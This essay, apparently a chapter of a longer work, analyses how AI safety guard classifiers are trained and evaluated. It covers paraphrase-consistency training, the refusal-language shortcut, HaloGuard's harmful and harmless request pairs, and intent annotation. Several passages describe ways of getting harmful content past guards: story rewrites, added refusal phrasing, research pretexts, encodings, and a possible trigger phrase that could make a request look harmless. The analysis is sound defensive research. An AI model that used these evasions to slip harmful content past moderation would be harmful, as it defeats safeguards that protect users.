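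Encoded text needs different treatment from scrambled text because it keeps its meaning, even though a reader who doesn't know the encoding can't understand it. The developer can therefore keep its original label, provided that harmless training texts appear in the same encodings as harmful ones. The same goes for misspellings and small changes of order that leave the meaning clear. Misspellings are a particular problem for probes, because a typing error sharply changes a language model's activations at that token. *Latent Undertow* found that this disturbance fades within a few tokens, so a probe that uses activations from slightly later in the text is less likely to be affected.

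## Guard models trained to score paraphrases alike

A good paraphrase should have the same label as the original, whereas a scrambled request may have no right label. Guard models often score a paraphrase and its original differently, however. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, trained six guard models to give every paraphrase of an answer the same score, without using labels. The models' average measure of inconsistent verdicts fell by 45% to 81%. This training doesn't target reliance on topic, because a guard can give every paraphrase the same wrong score. The published figures also imply that all six guards flagged more harmless answers after the training.

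### From one answer to one target

The guards read a user's request and an AI system's answer, and estimate the probability that the answer is safe. An answer passes at 0.5 or above. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, so it passed the first refusal and flagged the second. Pinneri and Louizos of Qualcomm described such inconsistencies in an earlier workshop paper, *When Meaning Doesn't Matter*. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) found them too. Rewriting harmful answers as stories raised ShieldGemma's miss rate by 20 percentage points and WildGuard's by 12.

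To make the training data, Pinneri and Louizos took prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. Qwen 1.5 4B, a small language model, answered each prompt and paraphrased its answer several times. The same model then judged whether each paraphrase kept the meaning, and the researchers discarded those it rejected. The guard scored the rest, and training moved the scores in each set towards a single target $\hat{p}$ by minimising

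$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat{p}|$$

where $p_i$ is the guard's score for paraphrase $i$ and $n$ is the number of paraphrases.

The researchers tried three targets: the mean of the scores, their median, and a "skew-aware" target of their own. For the skew-aware target, they convert each score to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and measure how lopsided the set is with Bowley's formula

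$$B = \frac{Q_3 + Q_1 - 2Q_2}{Q_3 - Q_1}$$

where $Q_1$, $Q_2$ and $Q_3$ are the quartiles. If a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, $B$ is positive and the target is low, for example the 25th percentile. If a few score much lower, the target is the 75th percentile. For a roughly symmetric set it is about the 40th.

Suppose five paraphrases score 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.95. The quartiles of the log-odds are −0.85, −0.41 and 1.39, so $B$ is 0.60 and the log-odds are skewed to the right.

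| Target | Value | Verdict the guard learns for all five |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.53 | safe |
| Median | 0.40 | unsafe |
| Skew-aware | 0.30 | unsafe |

The guard flagged three of the five paraphrases, but two high scores raise the mean above the threshold. The skew-aware target falls on the same side of the threshold as most of the scores.

The skew-aware target follows the majority of scores, so it isn't always cautious, although Pinneri and Louizos call it conservative. For scores of 0.05, 0.20, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, the mean is 0.47 and the skew-aware target is 0.70. If the two low scores belong to the only wordings that made the harm obvious, training toward 0.70 teaches the guard to overlook it.

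The training target comes from the guard's own current scores, so a guard that gave every answer 0.5 would have a loss of zero. The researchers needed a separate test of accuracy to see whether training had produced a better guard than that.

### Counting flips

The label flip rate is the share of answers for which at least one paraphrase gets the opposite verdict to the original. Pinneri and Louizos calculated it separately for answers that the guard first scored below 0.25, between 0.25 and 0.75, and above 0.75. Their headline average gives the three groups equal weight. In an appendix, they also split the answers at 0.5, where the verdict changes.

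| Guard model | Average flip rate, before → after | Flips among answers first judged unsafe | Flips among answers first judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.5% → 1.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.3% → 2.9% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.5% → 2.3% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.3% → 3.6% |
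| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.8% → 3.6% |

After training, all six guards had fewer flips among answers judged unsafe, but five of the six had more among answers judged safe. The safe group is probably much larger. The larger Granite Guardian had a flip rate of 0.06% among the answers it confidently judged safe, which is possible only if there were more than 1,500 of them. A small rise in the flip rate for safe answers could therefore add more flips than training removed among unsafe ones, and the paper gives no flip rate for all answers together.

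The average can also fall when no verdict changes. Temperature scaling, a standard way to correct overconfident scores, divides all the log-odds by one number. With a divisor of 5, a score of 0.10 becomes 0.39, which is still unsafe but now falls in the middle group. Temperature scaling cut ShieldGemma's averages from 30% and 35% to about 1% without changing any verdicts. Pinneri and Louizos point this out themselves, and it makes the split at 0.5 the better guide to what their training did.

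A smaller problem is that the three published rates for the larger Llama Guard after training average 27.8%, not 24.7%, which would make its improvement 37% instead of 45%.

Training towards the mean gave some of the lowest flip rates, but it did so by raising scores. The guards classified more text as safe, and some no longer gave any answer a score below 0.25. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a collection of answers with human safety labels, fell by about 0.7% for the larger guards and 1.3% for the smaller ones, relative to their accuracy before this training. Training towards the median lowered accuracy by similar amounts.

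### Where the extra accuracy came from

With the skew-aware target, accuracy on BeaverTails rose for five guards and fell by 0.1 percentage points for the smaller Granite Guardian. The average gain of about 2.5% that the paper reports is relative, and equals 1.6 percentage points. ShieldGemma's accuracy rose only from 48% to 49%, which is lower than the 57% a guard would score by flagging everything, since 1,733 of the test's 3,021 answers are harmful according to *When Refusal Looks Safe*.

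Pinneri and Louizos don't report false positives and false negatives, but their accuracy and F1 scores together determine both. If $E$ is the number of errors and $F_1$ treats "safe" as the class to find, the number of harmless answers that the guard correctly passed is

$$\frac{F_1 \, E}{2(1 - F_1)}.$$

Before training, the larger Llama Guard made 831 errors ($E$) and had an $F_1$ of 0.7483. Together these imply that it correctly passed 1,235 of the 1,288 harmless answers and flagged about 53. The other 778 errors were harmful answers that it missed.

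| Guard model | Harmless answers flagged, before → after | Harmful answers missed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% → 7% | 45% → 39% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 4% → 8% | 52% → 43% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 10% → 14% | 26% → 19% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 13% → 16% | 25% → 23% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 1% → 3% | 90% → 86% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 1% → 5% | 90% → 85% |

The calculation assumes that "safe" is the positive class, which the paper doesn't state. But the assumption fits the results of *When Refusal Looks Safe*, which measured the two untrained Llama Guards on the same test and found that they missed 47% and 52% of the harmful answers, close to the 45% and 52% here. Under the opposite assumption, ShieldGemma would flag nearly 90% of harmless answers, far more than it does elsewhere. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) found that across six benchmarks ShieldGemma 9B flagged 3.8% of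 harmless texts and missed 50.2% of harmful ones, while Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 4.8% and missed 34.5%.

So every guard became stricter. For guards that miss far more harm than they falsely flag, this raises accuracy on a test where most answers are harmful. The skew-aware target may well be the cause, because it lies below the median for both symmetric and right-skewed sets, and repeatedly training toward a slightly low target would lower scores in general. This fits one of the paper's examples, in which the larger Llama Guard scored a sexist remark about women and computer science at 0.94 and a paraphrase of it at 0.90. After training, the scores were 0.44 and 0.40, although there had been little inconsistency to correct. The shift corrected a mistake the guard had made on both versions.

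Pinneri and Louizos argue that the gain in accuracy must reflect a change in what the guards had learned, because temperature scaling can't change accuracy. Moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6 could, though, without any change in what a guard had learned. A fair test would move the original guard's cut-off until it flagged as many harmless answers as the paraphrase-trained guard, then compare how many harmful answers each missed.

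### Unfamiliar styles and doubtful paraphrases

To check that the guards hadn't just memorised one paraphraser's habits, the researchers rewrote answers in four styles absent from training: Shakespeare, legal prose, melodrama and pirate talk. Among answers that the guards first scored below 0.25, verdicts flipped less often after training for all six guards. Among those first scored above 0.75, the flip rate fell for three guards but rose for the other three, from 18.9% to 26.9% for the larger Granite Guardian, from 6.5% to 10.0% for the larger Llama Guard, and from 13.3% to 17.0% for the smaller Llama Guard. Generally lower scores would help explain these rises, since safe answers would start closer to the threshold and an odd style could more easily push them below it.

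Some of these flips may be correct. Rewriting a blunt remark about immigrants in a pirate's voice can make it mocking. Even the ordinary paraphrases aren't always equivalent. The paper pairs a sentence saying that some people must return to their "respective national jurisdictions" with "They should go back to their own country". The larger Llama Guard scored the first at 0.50 and the second at 0.02. Many readers would also find the second more hostile, but the training treats the difference in scores as an error.

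How often this happens depends on the judge. Pinneri and Louizos tested Qwen on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5, and counted a rating of at least 4 as the same meaning. When Qwen accepted a pair, it was right 64% of the time. Accepting only pairs for which Qwen was at least 98% confident raised this to 92%, but left just 24 pairs, including only 22 of the 338 that had the same meaning. In the main text, Pinneri and Louizos report that the judge's precision was over 90%, which holds only for a filter about this strict, but in the appendix they describe filtering by confidence as optional.

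The 64% probably understates the quality of the training data, because only a quarter of the test pairs had the same meaning, while most attempts at a paraphrase presumably succeed. If 80% of Qwen's own paraphrases were good and it judged them with the same error rates as in the test, about 96% of those it accepted would be good. But Qwen might miss its own mistakes more often than those of others.

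### A consistent error about topic

In a very simplified guard, the score for each paraphrase is a weighted sum

$$p_i = \alpha\, t + \beta\, a + \gamma\, w_i$$

where $t$ stands for the topic, $a$ for the act and $w_i$ for the wording. All the paraphrases in a set have the same topic and the same act, so those terms cancel when the loss compares a score with a target taken from the same set, such as the median:

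$$|p_i - \hat{p}| = |\gamma|\,|w_i - \hat{w}|$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the wording value at the target. Making $\gamma$ smaller lowers the loss, but nothing puts pressure on $\alpha$. The guard can become perfectly consistent while relying on topic as much as ever.

Hu reports an error that could survive this training. Two general-purpose models used as moderators, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, flagged a sentence about how hard and how freeing it was to come out to one's parents. If a guard flags that sentence because it mentions a sexual identity, it will probably flag every faithful paraphrase too. The flip rate is then zero and the loss close to zero, so the guard meets the paper's definition of perfect robustness for this sentence. Real guards respond to a mix of topic and wording, but replacing a trigger word with a synonym doesn't change the topic.

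Training can even move a harmless sentence's score toward its paraphrase's wrong score. Before training, the larger Llama Guard flagged "Don't let anyone in", which scored 0.21, but not its paraphrase "Prevent any unauthorized access", which scored 0.90. After training, they scored 0.12 and 0.44, and the guard flagged both. The prompt isn't shown. Flagging both may be right if the conversation was about keeping out immigrants, but if it was about a locked building, training increased the number of false positives from one to two.

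Evidence from outside guard models suggests that training a model to be consistent has no reliable effect on its use of shortcuts. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) planted known faults in open language models and then trained the models to answer consistently. One fault was a reliance on words such as "ambiance", which predicted a restaurant review's rating in training but predicted the opposite in the test. Training on labels the models generated themselves reduced this fault in half of 173 runs, as would be expected by chance. It reduced sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's wrong answers, in only a quarter of runs. Africa and Mani argue that consistency training tends to reinforce errors that persist across the variations it uses. Their methods mostly compared different samples, formats or prompts rather than paraphrases, but the argument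 applies directly to a guard that reacts to the topic however a request is worded.

Correct labels would remove this difficulty. Training on labelled paraphrases, like those in the training data for *AprielGuard*, penalises a guard for flagging a harmless answer even if it flags every version. The developer still needs harmless texts on sensitive subjects to paraphrase. In the first section's imaginary training set, writing 45 versions of each of the ten harmless biology texts would produce as many harmless texts as the 450 harmful ones. But they would still describe only ten situations, and paraphrasing only the harmless texts would add another shortcut, because the guard could learn to treat signs of paraphrasing as evidence that a text is harmless.

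Pinneri and Louizos could have used the data they had to test whether training made the guards rely less on topic. ToxiGen includes harmless statements about minority groups. They could have compared how many of these each guard flagged before and after training, at an equal rate of missed harm, to see whether it had become better at telling a mention of a group from an attack on it.

### Refusal phrases as a sign of safety

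Llama Guard's uneven scores for refusals recall the shortcut from the first section, in which a guard rates an answer as safe because it is worded like a refusal. *When Refusal Looks Safe* looked for the source of this shortcut in the labels of two training sets for guard models. In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests are labeled "harmless". In GR-Train, only 0.58% of such refusals are labeled "harmful".

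Most of these labels are presumably right, but the sets contain almost no harmful answers that use the language of refusal. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) had already tested whether an apology misleads language models that evaluate safety, because refusals often include one.

Guards trained on the two audited sets were the most affected, and smaller versions of a guard were generally weaker than larger ones. Two guards trained on Aegis2 or data derived from it were affected much less. Aegis2 includes 5,200 added artificial safe answers. Some refuse outright, while others explain a risk, offer other help or steer the conversation elsewhere, so guards trained on them are exposed to many forms of safe answer. The guards compared are existing products that also differ in their underlying models, so the comparison doesn't prove that the added answers made the difference.

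Paraphrase training seems unlikely to remove this shortcut, because a paraphrase of a refusal is still a refusal. Training a guard to score unusual refusals as highly as familiar ones prevents false positives like the 0.41 above, but it may also extend the shortcut to more wordings of refusal. Neither paper tested the combination.

*When Refusal Looks Safe* masks parts of the model instead of the text. The researchers looked for attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) and individual neurons that seemed to make the guard's verdict depend on refusal language. For most guards, they used 300 cases in which this language had wrongly changed the verdict and 150 ordinary answers on which the guard's behaviour should stay the same. They then switched off the heads and neurons they had identified, between 0.7% and 8.6% of the total, without retraining the rest.

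Across seven guards, the average share of harmful answers that could get past the guard with refusal language added fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while F1 on unaltered answers barely changed (75.3 to 75.0). The guards still recognised genuine refusals about as well as before. On BeaverTails, which was not used in the search, the failures fell from 17.0% to 4.0%. As with masking words, removing too much can make a guard worse. When the researchers switched off only neurons in WildGuard, the failures disappeared on the main test, but F1 fell from 76 to 42.

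To apply this method to topic, a developer would first need examples that isolate topic. Refusal language is easy to isolate because a harmful answer keeps its label with or without it, but taking "virus" out of a question about vaccines changes the question. The developer would instead need counterfactual pairs, and would look for the components that make the guard flag both texts in a pair.

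## HaloGuard: pairing harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

Developers can also put counterfactual pairs, which share a topic but differ in the act, into the training data. Astroware AI built its open guard model *HaloGuard 1.0* around such pairs. In the company's own tests, it scored higher on average than several larger guard models, including one more than 30 times its size. But Astroware didn't test how much the pairs contributed, and some studies of other language tasks have found that pairs help no more than the same amount of ordinary text.

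### Horror films and bad reviews

HaloGuard's developers took the idea from research on other kinds of text. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid online workers to rewrite negative film reviews as positive and positive ones as negative, changing as little as possible. In the original reviews, "horror" predicted a negative verdict and "romantic" a positive one. The workers had no reason to change a film's genre, so these words no longer predicted the verdict in the combined set of original and rewritten reviews. Genre is part of a film's topic, so this is close to the problem of safety classifiers that judge a request by its topic.

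The table shows the accuracy of a simple classifier based on word frequencies and of BERT after training on either 3,400 ordinary reviews or 3,400 reviews in pairs.

| Test | Word-based, ordinary reviews | Word-based, pairs | BERT, ordinary reviews | BERT, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 85.1% | 83.7% | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Rewritten film reviews | 54.3% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 95.1% |
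| Amazon reviews | 74.7% | 77.1% | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter posts | 61.2% | 66.5% | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 81.8% | 87.6% | 85.3% | 89.4% |

Both classifiers lost a little accuracy on the original reviews but did better on everything else, including three kinds of text they weren't trained on.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) tested models by editing benchmark examples just enough to change the right answer, then checking whether the model's answer changed too. HaloGuard's developers used pairs for training and had a language model write them. Kaushik and colleagues' workers took about five minutes to rewrite each review, which would be far too slow for the 155,769 harmless twins in HaloGuard's source data.

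### From arson to fire investigation

HaloGuard's constitution has 46 parts, 29 about kinds of harm and 17 about ordinary subjects such as programming, with 2,940 subcategories in total. Each harmful subcategory lists words that harmful and harmless requests share, and the harmless uses that a classifier is most likely to mistake for harmful ones. For example, one subcategory of arson covers accelerants, which make a fire spread. Its shared words are "accelerant", "flammable liquid", "pour pattern" and "ignition point", and its harmless uses include analysing a fire investigation report and lighting a campfire.

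The language model writes each harmful request together with a harmless one on the same topic, imitating the length and tone of a real prompt. An invented example is the pair "Which accelerant will burn down a warehouse without leaving a pour pattern?" and "How do investigators recognise the pour pattern an accelerant leaves in a warehouse?" Only the harmful subcategories have pairs, so there are fewer sets of pairs than the total of 2,940 subcategories. That total also includes 524 subcategories of ordinary subjects and harmless subcategories within each kind of harm. The published violence file, for example, has 17 harmful subcategories and 15 harmless ones.

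| Type of training record | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 440,545 | 35.0% |
| Harmless but close to a harmful subject | 602,769 | 47.9% |
| Ordinary harmless | 216,137 | 17.2% |

Topic still predicts the label to some extent in this mix, by the condition in the first section, because about 42% of the records on sensitive subjects are harmful and none of the records on ordinary subjects are. But a classifier can't do well just by flagging sensitive subjects, since most records about them are harmless.

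The ordinary records also keep the classifier from judging a request by its phrasing alone. A request to make a nerve agent might be paired with a harmless question about which treaty bans it. From such pairs alone, a classifier could learn that "How do I make" is a sign of harm. An ordinary record such as "How do I make sourdough?" shows that the phrase is harmless with another topic, so the classifier has to consider the topic and the act together.

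### The same wrappers on both sides

HaloGuard applied the same wrappers and translations to harmful and harmless training requests, so that neither a wrapper nor a translation would signal harm. The wrappers include more than 60 attack patterns, such as role-plays and research pretexts, along with mechanical changes such as Base64 encoding and look-alike letters.

The translating model had to name the original's tone and preserve it, because polished prose could otherwise mark a text as a translation.

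The harmful and harmless sides still weren't equal in size. Translation models refused some of the harmful requests, typically 5% to 20% in each language. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes the balance within each language as about one to one, but by its own figures, harmful requests make up 45% of the English records and only 25% to 36% in the other language groups. A text's language therefore carries some information about its label.

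### Signs that give the harmless twin away

The harmless twins may also have telltale features. Each must take one of nine approaches, such as legal, historical, journalistic or forensic. Its specification names four to six real laws, court cases, agencies or similar references, and ends with a warning that the text must not give operational detail. It is unclear from *HaloGuard 1.0* whether this warning appears in the finished training prompts. If it does, the classifier could learn that a request ending in "don't include operational details" is harmless, and an attacker could add those words to a harmful request to get it past the classifier.

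Even without the warning, the classifier could learn to treat a scholarly tone or the name of a law as a sign that a request is harmless. Training on harmful requests that claim a research purpose should weaken this shortcut, but *HaloGuard 1.0* reports no test of whether it does. The developers could test this by writing harmful requests that cite real laws and harmless ones that don't, then checking whether the classifier makes more errors on them.

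Kaushik and colleagues did check for signs of rewriting, and found that BERT could tell original reviews from rewritten ones 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This mattered less in their data because workers had rewritten positive reviews as negative and negative ones as positive, so signs of rewriting didn't reveal which kind a review was. In HaloGuard's pairs, only the harmless requests follow the nine approaches, so any signs of those approaches would reveal the label.

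### Results against other guard models

HaloGuard's developers compared it with other open guards on seven sets of labelled prompts. They had taken examples and realistic phrasing from the training portions of four of these (ToxicChat, WildGuard and two versions of Aegis). The other three were OpenAI Moderation, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench. The table gives average F1, calculated from the published scores.

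| Guard model | Parameters | All seven sets | Four sets used in HaloGuard's training | Other three sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 1.0, larger | 4 billion | 92.1 | 89.5 | 95.5 |
| HaloGuard 1.0, smaller | 0.8 billion | 90.9 | 88.5 | 94.1 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 billion | 87.0 | 84.1 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 86.2 | 83.8 | 89.4 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 85.8 | 82.5 | 90.2 |
| NemoGuard | 8 billion | 82.9 | 81.4 | 84.9 |
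| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 75.9 | 65.7 | 89.6 |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 70.0 | 67.0 | 74.1 |

The smaller HaloGuard still leads PolyGuard by 3.2 points on the other three sets, so familiar data probably doesn't explain all of its advantage. Nearly all of that lead comes from the OpenAI Moderation set, because both models score about 99 or 100 on the other two.

The smaller model had a false positive rate of 4.3% and a false negative rate of 9.5%. *HaloGuard 1.0* doesn't give these rates for the other guards, so the comparison can't show whether HaloGuard flags fewer harmless prompts than they do, which is the purpose of the pairs. The paper also gives two sets of rates for the larger model. Compared with the smaller model, the larger one mainly catches more harm in one set and mainly makes fewer false positives in the other.

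The developers argue that many of HaloGuard's apparent errors are labeling mistakes in the benchmarks. They reviewed 1,420 errors and judged that 77% of the apparent false negatives were harmless prompts, such as a request for 20 ways to say "I hate you", but that 97% of the false positives were genuine mistakes by HaloGuard. Relabeling the harmless prompts reduced the smaller model's false negative rate to 3.1%. Some of the corrections look right, but the developers judged them by HaloGuard's own constitution. They also checked only the errors, so they wouldn't have found cases where a wrong label had made HaloGuard look right.

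False positives were much more common on PolyGuardPrompts, a test in 17 languages. The smaller model flagged 22.1% of harmless prompts in English, 22.5% in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and 16.2% in European languages and Hebrew's group, so non-Latin script alone no longer seems to cause most false positives. But the model flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Hindi and 62.7% in Thai, the only Indic and Southeast Asian languages in the test.

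The developers blame a shortage of harmful training examples in these two groups. Their figures don't support this, since harmful requests make up a larger share of the records in both groups than in the Chinese, Japanese and Korean group. Fewer harmful examples would also usually make a classifier flag less.

None of the published experiments isolates the effect of the pairs, because HaloGuard also differs from competing classifiers in its underlying model, constitution, ordinary records and translations. A direct test would replace the harmless request in each pair with some other harmless request, retrain the model and compare false positives on sensitive subjects at an equal rate of missed harm.

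### When pairs did not help

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) ran a similar comparison in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, they trained RoBERTa on either 8,300 examples from Kaushik and colleagues' edited data or 8,300 ordinary ones. The edited data gave no advantage on unfamiliar kinds of text and made the model worse on sentences with an irrelevant negation added. The edited data was also less varied, with 42,500 different four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary data. Adding either edited or ordinary examples to the 1,700 originals improved results.

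Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found a similar pattern. On unfamiliar text, RoBERTa was 70.0% accurate after training on edited data and 73.8% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. For BERT, which had less pretraining, the figures were 60.2% and 59.7%. Editors often used words like "not" to create a contradiction, which strengthened an existing shortcut of treating negation as a sign of contradiction. On examples where negation didn't signal a contradiction, accuracy was 49.6% with edited data and 57.5% with ordinary data.

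Joshi and He also explain how pairs can hide useful evidence. Suppose a request's stated purpose and the detail it asks for both help to reveal harm. Let $x_2$ measure the detail, let $y$ be 1 for harmful and −1 for harmless, and let $\mu_2$ be the average of $x_2y$ in the original data. If every edit changes only the purpose and flips the label, each twin has the same $x_2$ and the opposite $y$. Across the pairs,

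$$\mathbb{E}[x_2y] = \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_2 = 0.$$

In Joshi and He's simple linear model, the classifier then ignores the detail altogether. They prove that training on pairs can work worse than training without them if the edited features carry too little of the useful information. In their experiments, a model trained only on edits that inserted words was 67.8% accurate on edits that replaced words, compared with 75.2% for a model trained on ordinary examples.

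More varied edits are one remedy. Joshi and He raised accuracy on unfamiliar text by including more types of edit while keeping the amount of data fixed. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used looser, machine-written edits of film reviews, which gave better results than Kaushik and colleagues' minimal edits on most unfamiliar kinds of text. *DISCO* (2022) used GPT-3 to write edits for natural language inference and improved results on most tests of robustness.

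In *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) show in theory that machine-written edits may fail to remove a shortcut if the system writing them infers the most likely context of each text. HaloGuard could have this problem if its language model always writes harmless questions about chemicals as if they came from the same sort of person.

HaloGuard's design follows much of this advice. Its harmless twins are new requests rather than minimal edits, and they differ from the harmful requests in purpose and practical detail. This makes them more varied, but it can also add features that give away the label. It is less clear whether pairs still help at HaloGuard's scale. In Joshi and He's natural language inference tests, pairs helped only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples, and HaloGuard has more than a million.

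However, these studies measured overall accuracy, while a safety developer may care most about false positives on a few subjects. Kale and Vishwanath's matched examples did reduce such false positives in detecting prompt injections, a task closer to HaloGuard's, but the probes then missed more attacks in some settings.

### Writing down what the user wants

A training set can also state the act directly. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had six students read prompts, describe in one sentence what each user wanted, and label each prompt harmful or harmless. The researchers chose prompts from WildGuard's data that were hard for an earlier classifier to judge. The resulting dataset, AIMS, has 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts.

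A Llama model trained to give only the label had an average F1 of 66.8 on two validation sets. Training it to write the user's intent before the label raised this to 75.0. A second experiment compared two rewards for reinforcement learning, and the model wrote an intent under both. Rewarding only correct labels gave an average F1 of 81.8 on five benchmarks. Also rewarding descriptions of intent that matched human-written ones raised this to 83.6.

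The second gain was uneven across benchmarks. F1 rose from 90.4 to 95.8 on XSTest, which includes harmless questions with alarming words, but fell from 83.3 to 80.8 on Aegis 2.0. In another comparison, better labels helped about as much as the descriptions. Replacing WildGuard's original labels with the students' labels raised F1 from 80.0 to 81.1, and adding the students' descriptions raised it further to 82.2.

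A model can describe the act correctly and still give the wrong label. For a few harmless ToxicChat prompts, the model trained without rewards gave nearly the same description as the rewarded model but labelled the prompt harmful. Ferrao and colleagues attribute these errors to alarming keywords. A developer would therefore need to check both the description and whether the label follows from it.

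### Pairs of images

Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to images in *SafetyPairs*. They took unsafe images and used an editing model to remove whatever made them unsafe, such as a weapon or an insulting gesture, while leaving the rest alone. An automatic check rejected 72% of the edits, and people rejected 23% of those that remained. The finished set has 1,510 pairs.

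Eight general-purpose models were only 0.2 to 5.0 percentage points less accurate on these images than on the ordinary images in the source dataset. Their most common mistake was to label both images in a pair safe. GPT-4o, for example, caught only 39% of the unsafe images. Missed harm was therefore a bigger problem in this test than false positives caused by a shared subject.

Helbling and colleagues also trained small classifiers on 2 to 32 images per class. Adding the edited images improved results on real images left out of training, which fits Joshi and He's finding that pairs help most when data is scarce. Some of the improvement may come from having more training examples rather than from the pairing. Because the researchers edited only unsafe images, every safe twin is machine-edited. With more training data, a classifier might learn to treat signs of editing as signs of safety.

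### When the words are the same

The two requests in a counterfactual pair must differ in their text, so a pair can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker who sends the same question. The classifier's developers could add a purpose to the harmless version, such as "for my vaccine research", but an attacker can write that too. HaloGuard's harmful examples include research pretexts, which should teach the classifier not to trust such claims. This would make the classifier harder to fool, but honest users would also benefit less from explaining their purpose.

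HaloGuard's harmless examples don't fill this gap, because its developers rejected or rewrote any that asked for operational detail. The pairs mostly train HaloGuard to distinguish discussing a dangerous subject from asking for practical instructions. This should help students, journalists and historians, but a vaccine developer's practical question may look more like the harmful half of a pair. For the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, HaloGuard's constitution allows only a narrow range of harmless requests by design.

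People also find such requests hard to label. On the AIMS prompts that more than one student judged, agreement on whether they were harmful was only 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers had selected difficult prompts, so agreement on ordinary ones would probably be higher. Ferrao and colleagues examined three more advanced training methods, and about 30% of the basic model's errors, including some on dual-use requests, remained after all three.

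The HaloGuard paper suggests that an application could ask the user for clarification instead of blocking an uncertain request. That could help someone who left out a harmless reason, but the classifier still couldn't check whether the reason was true.
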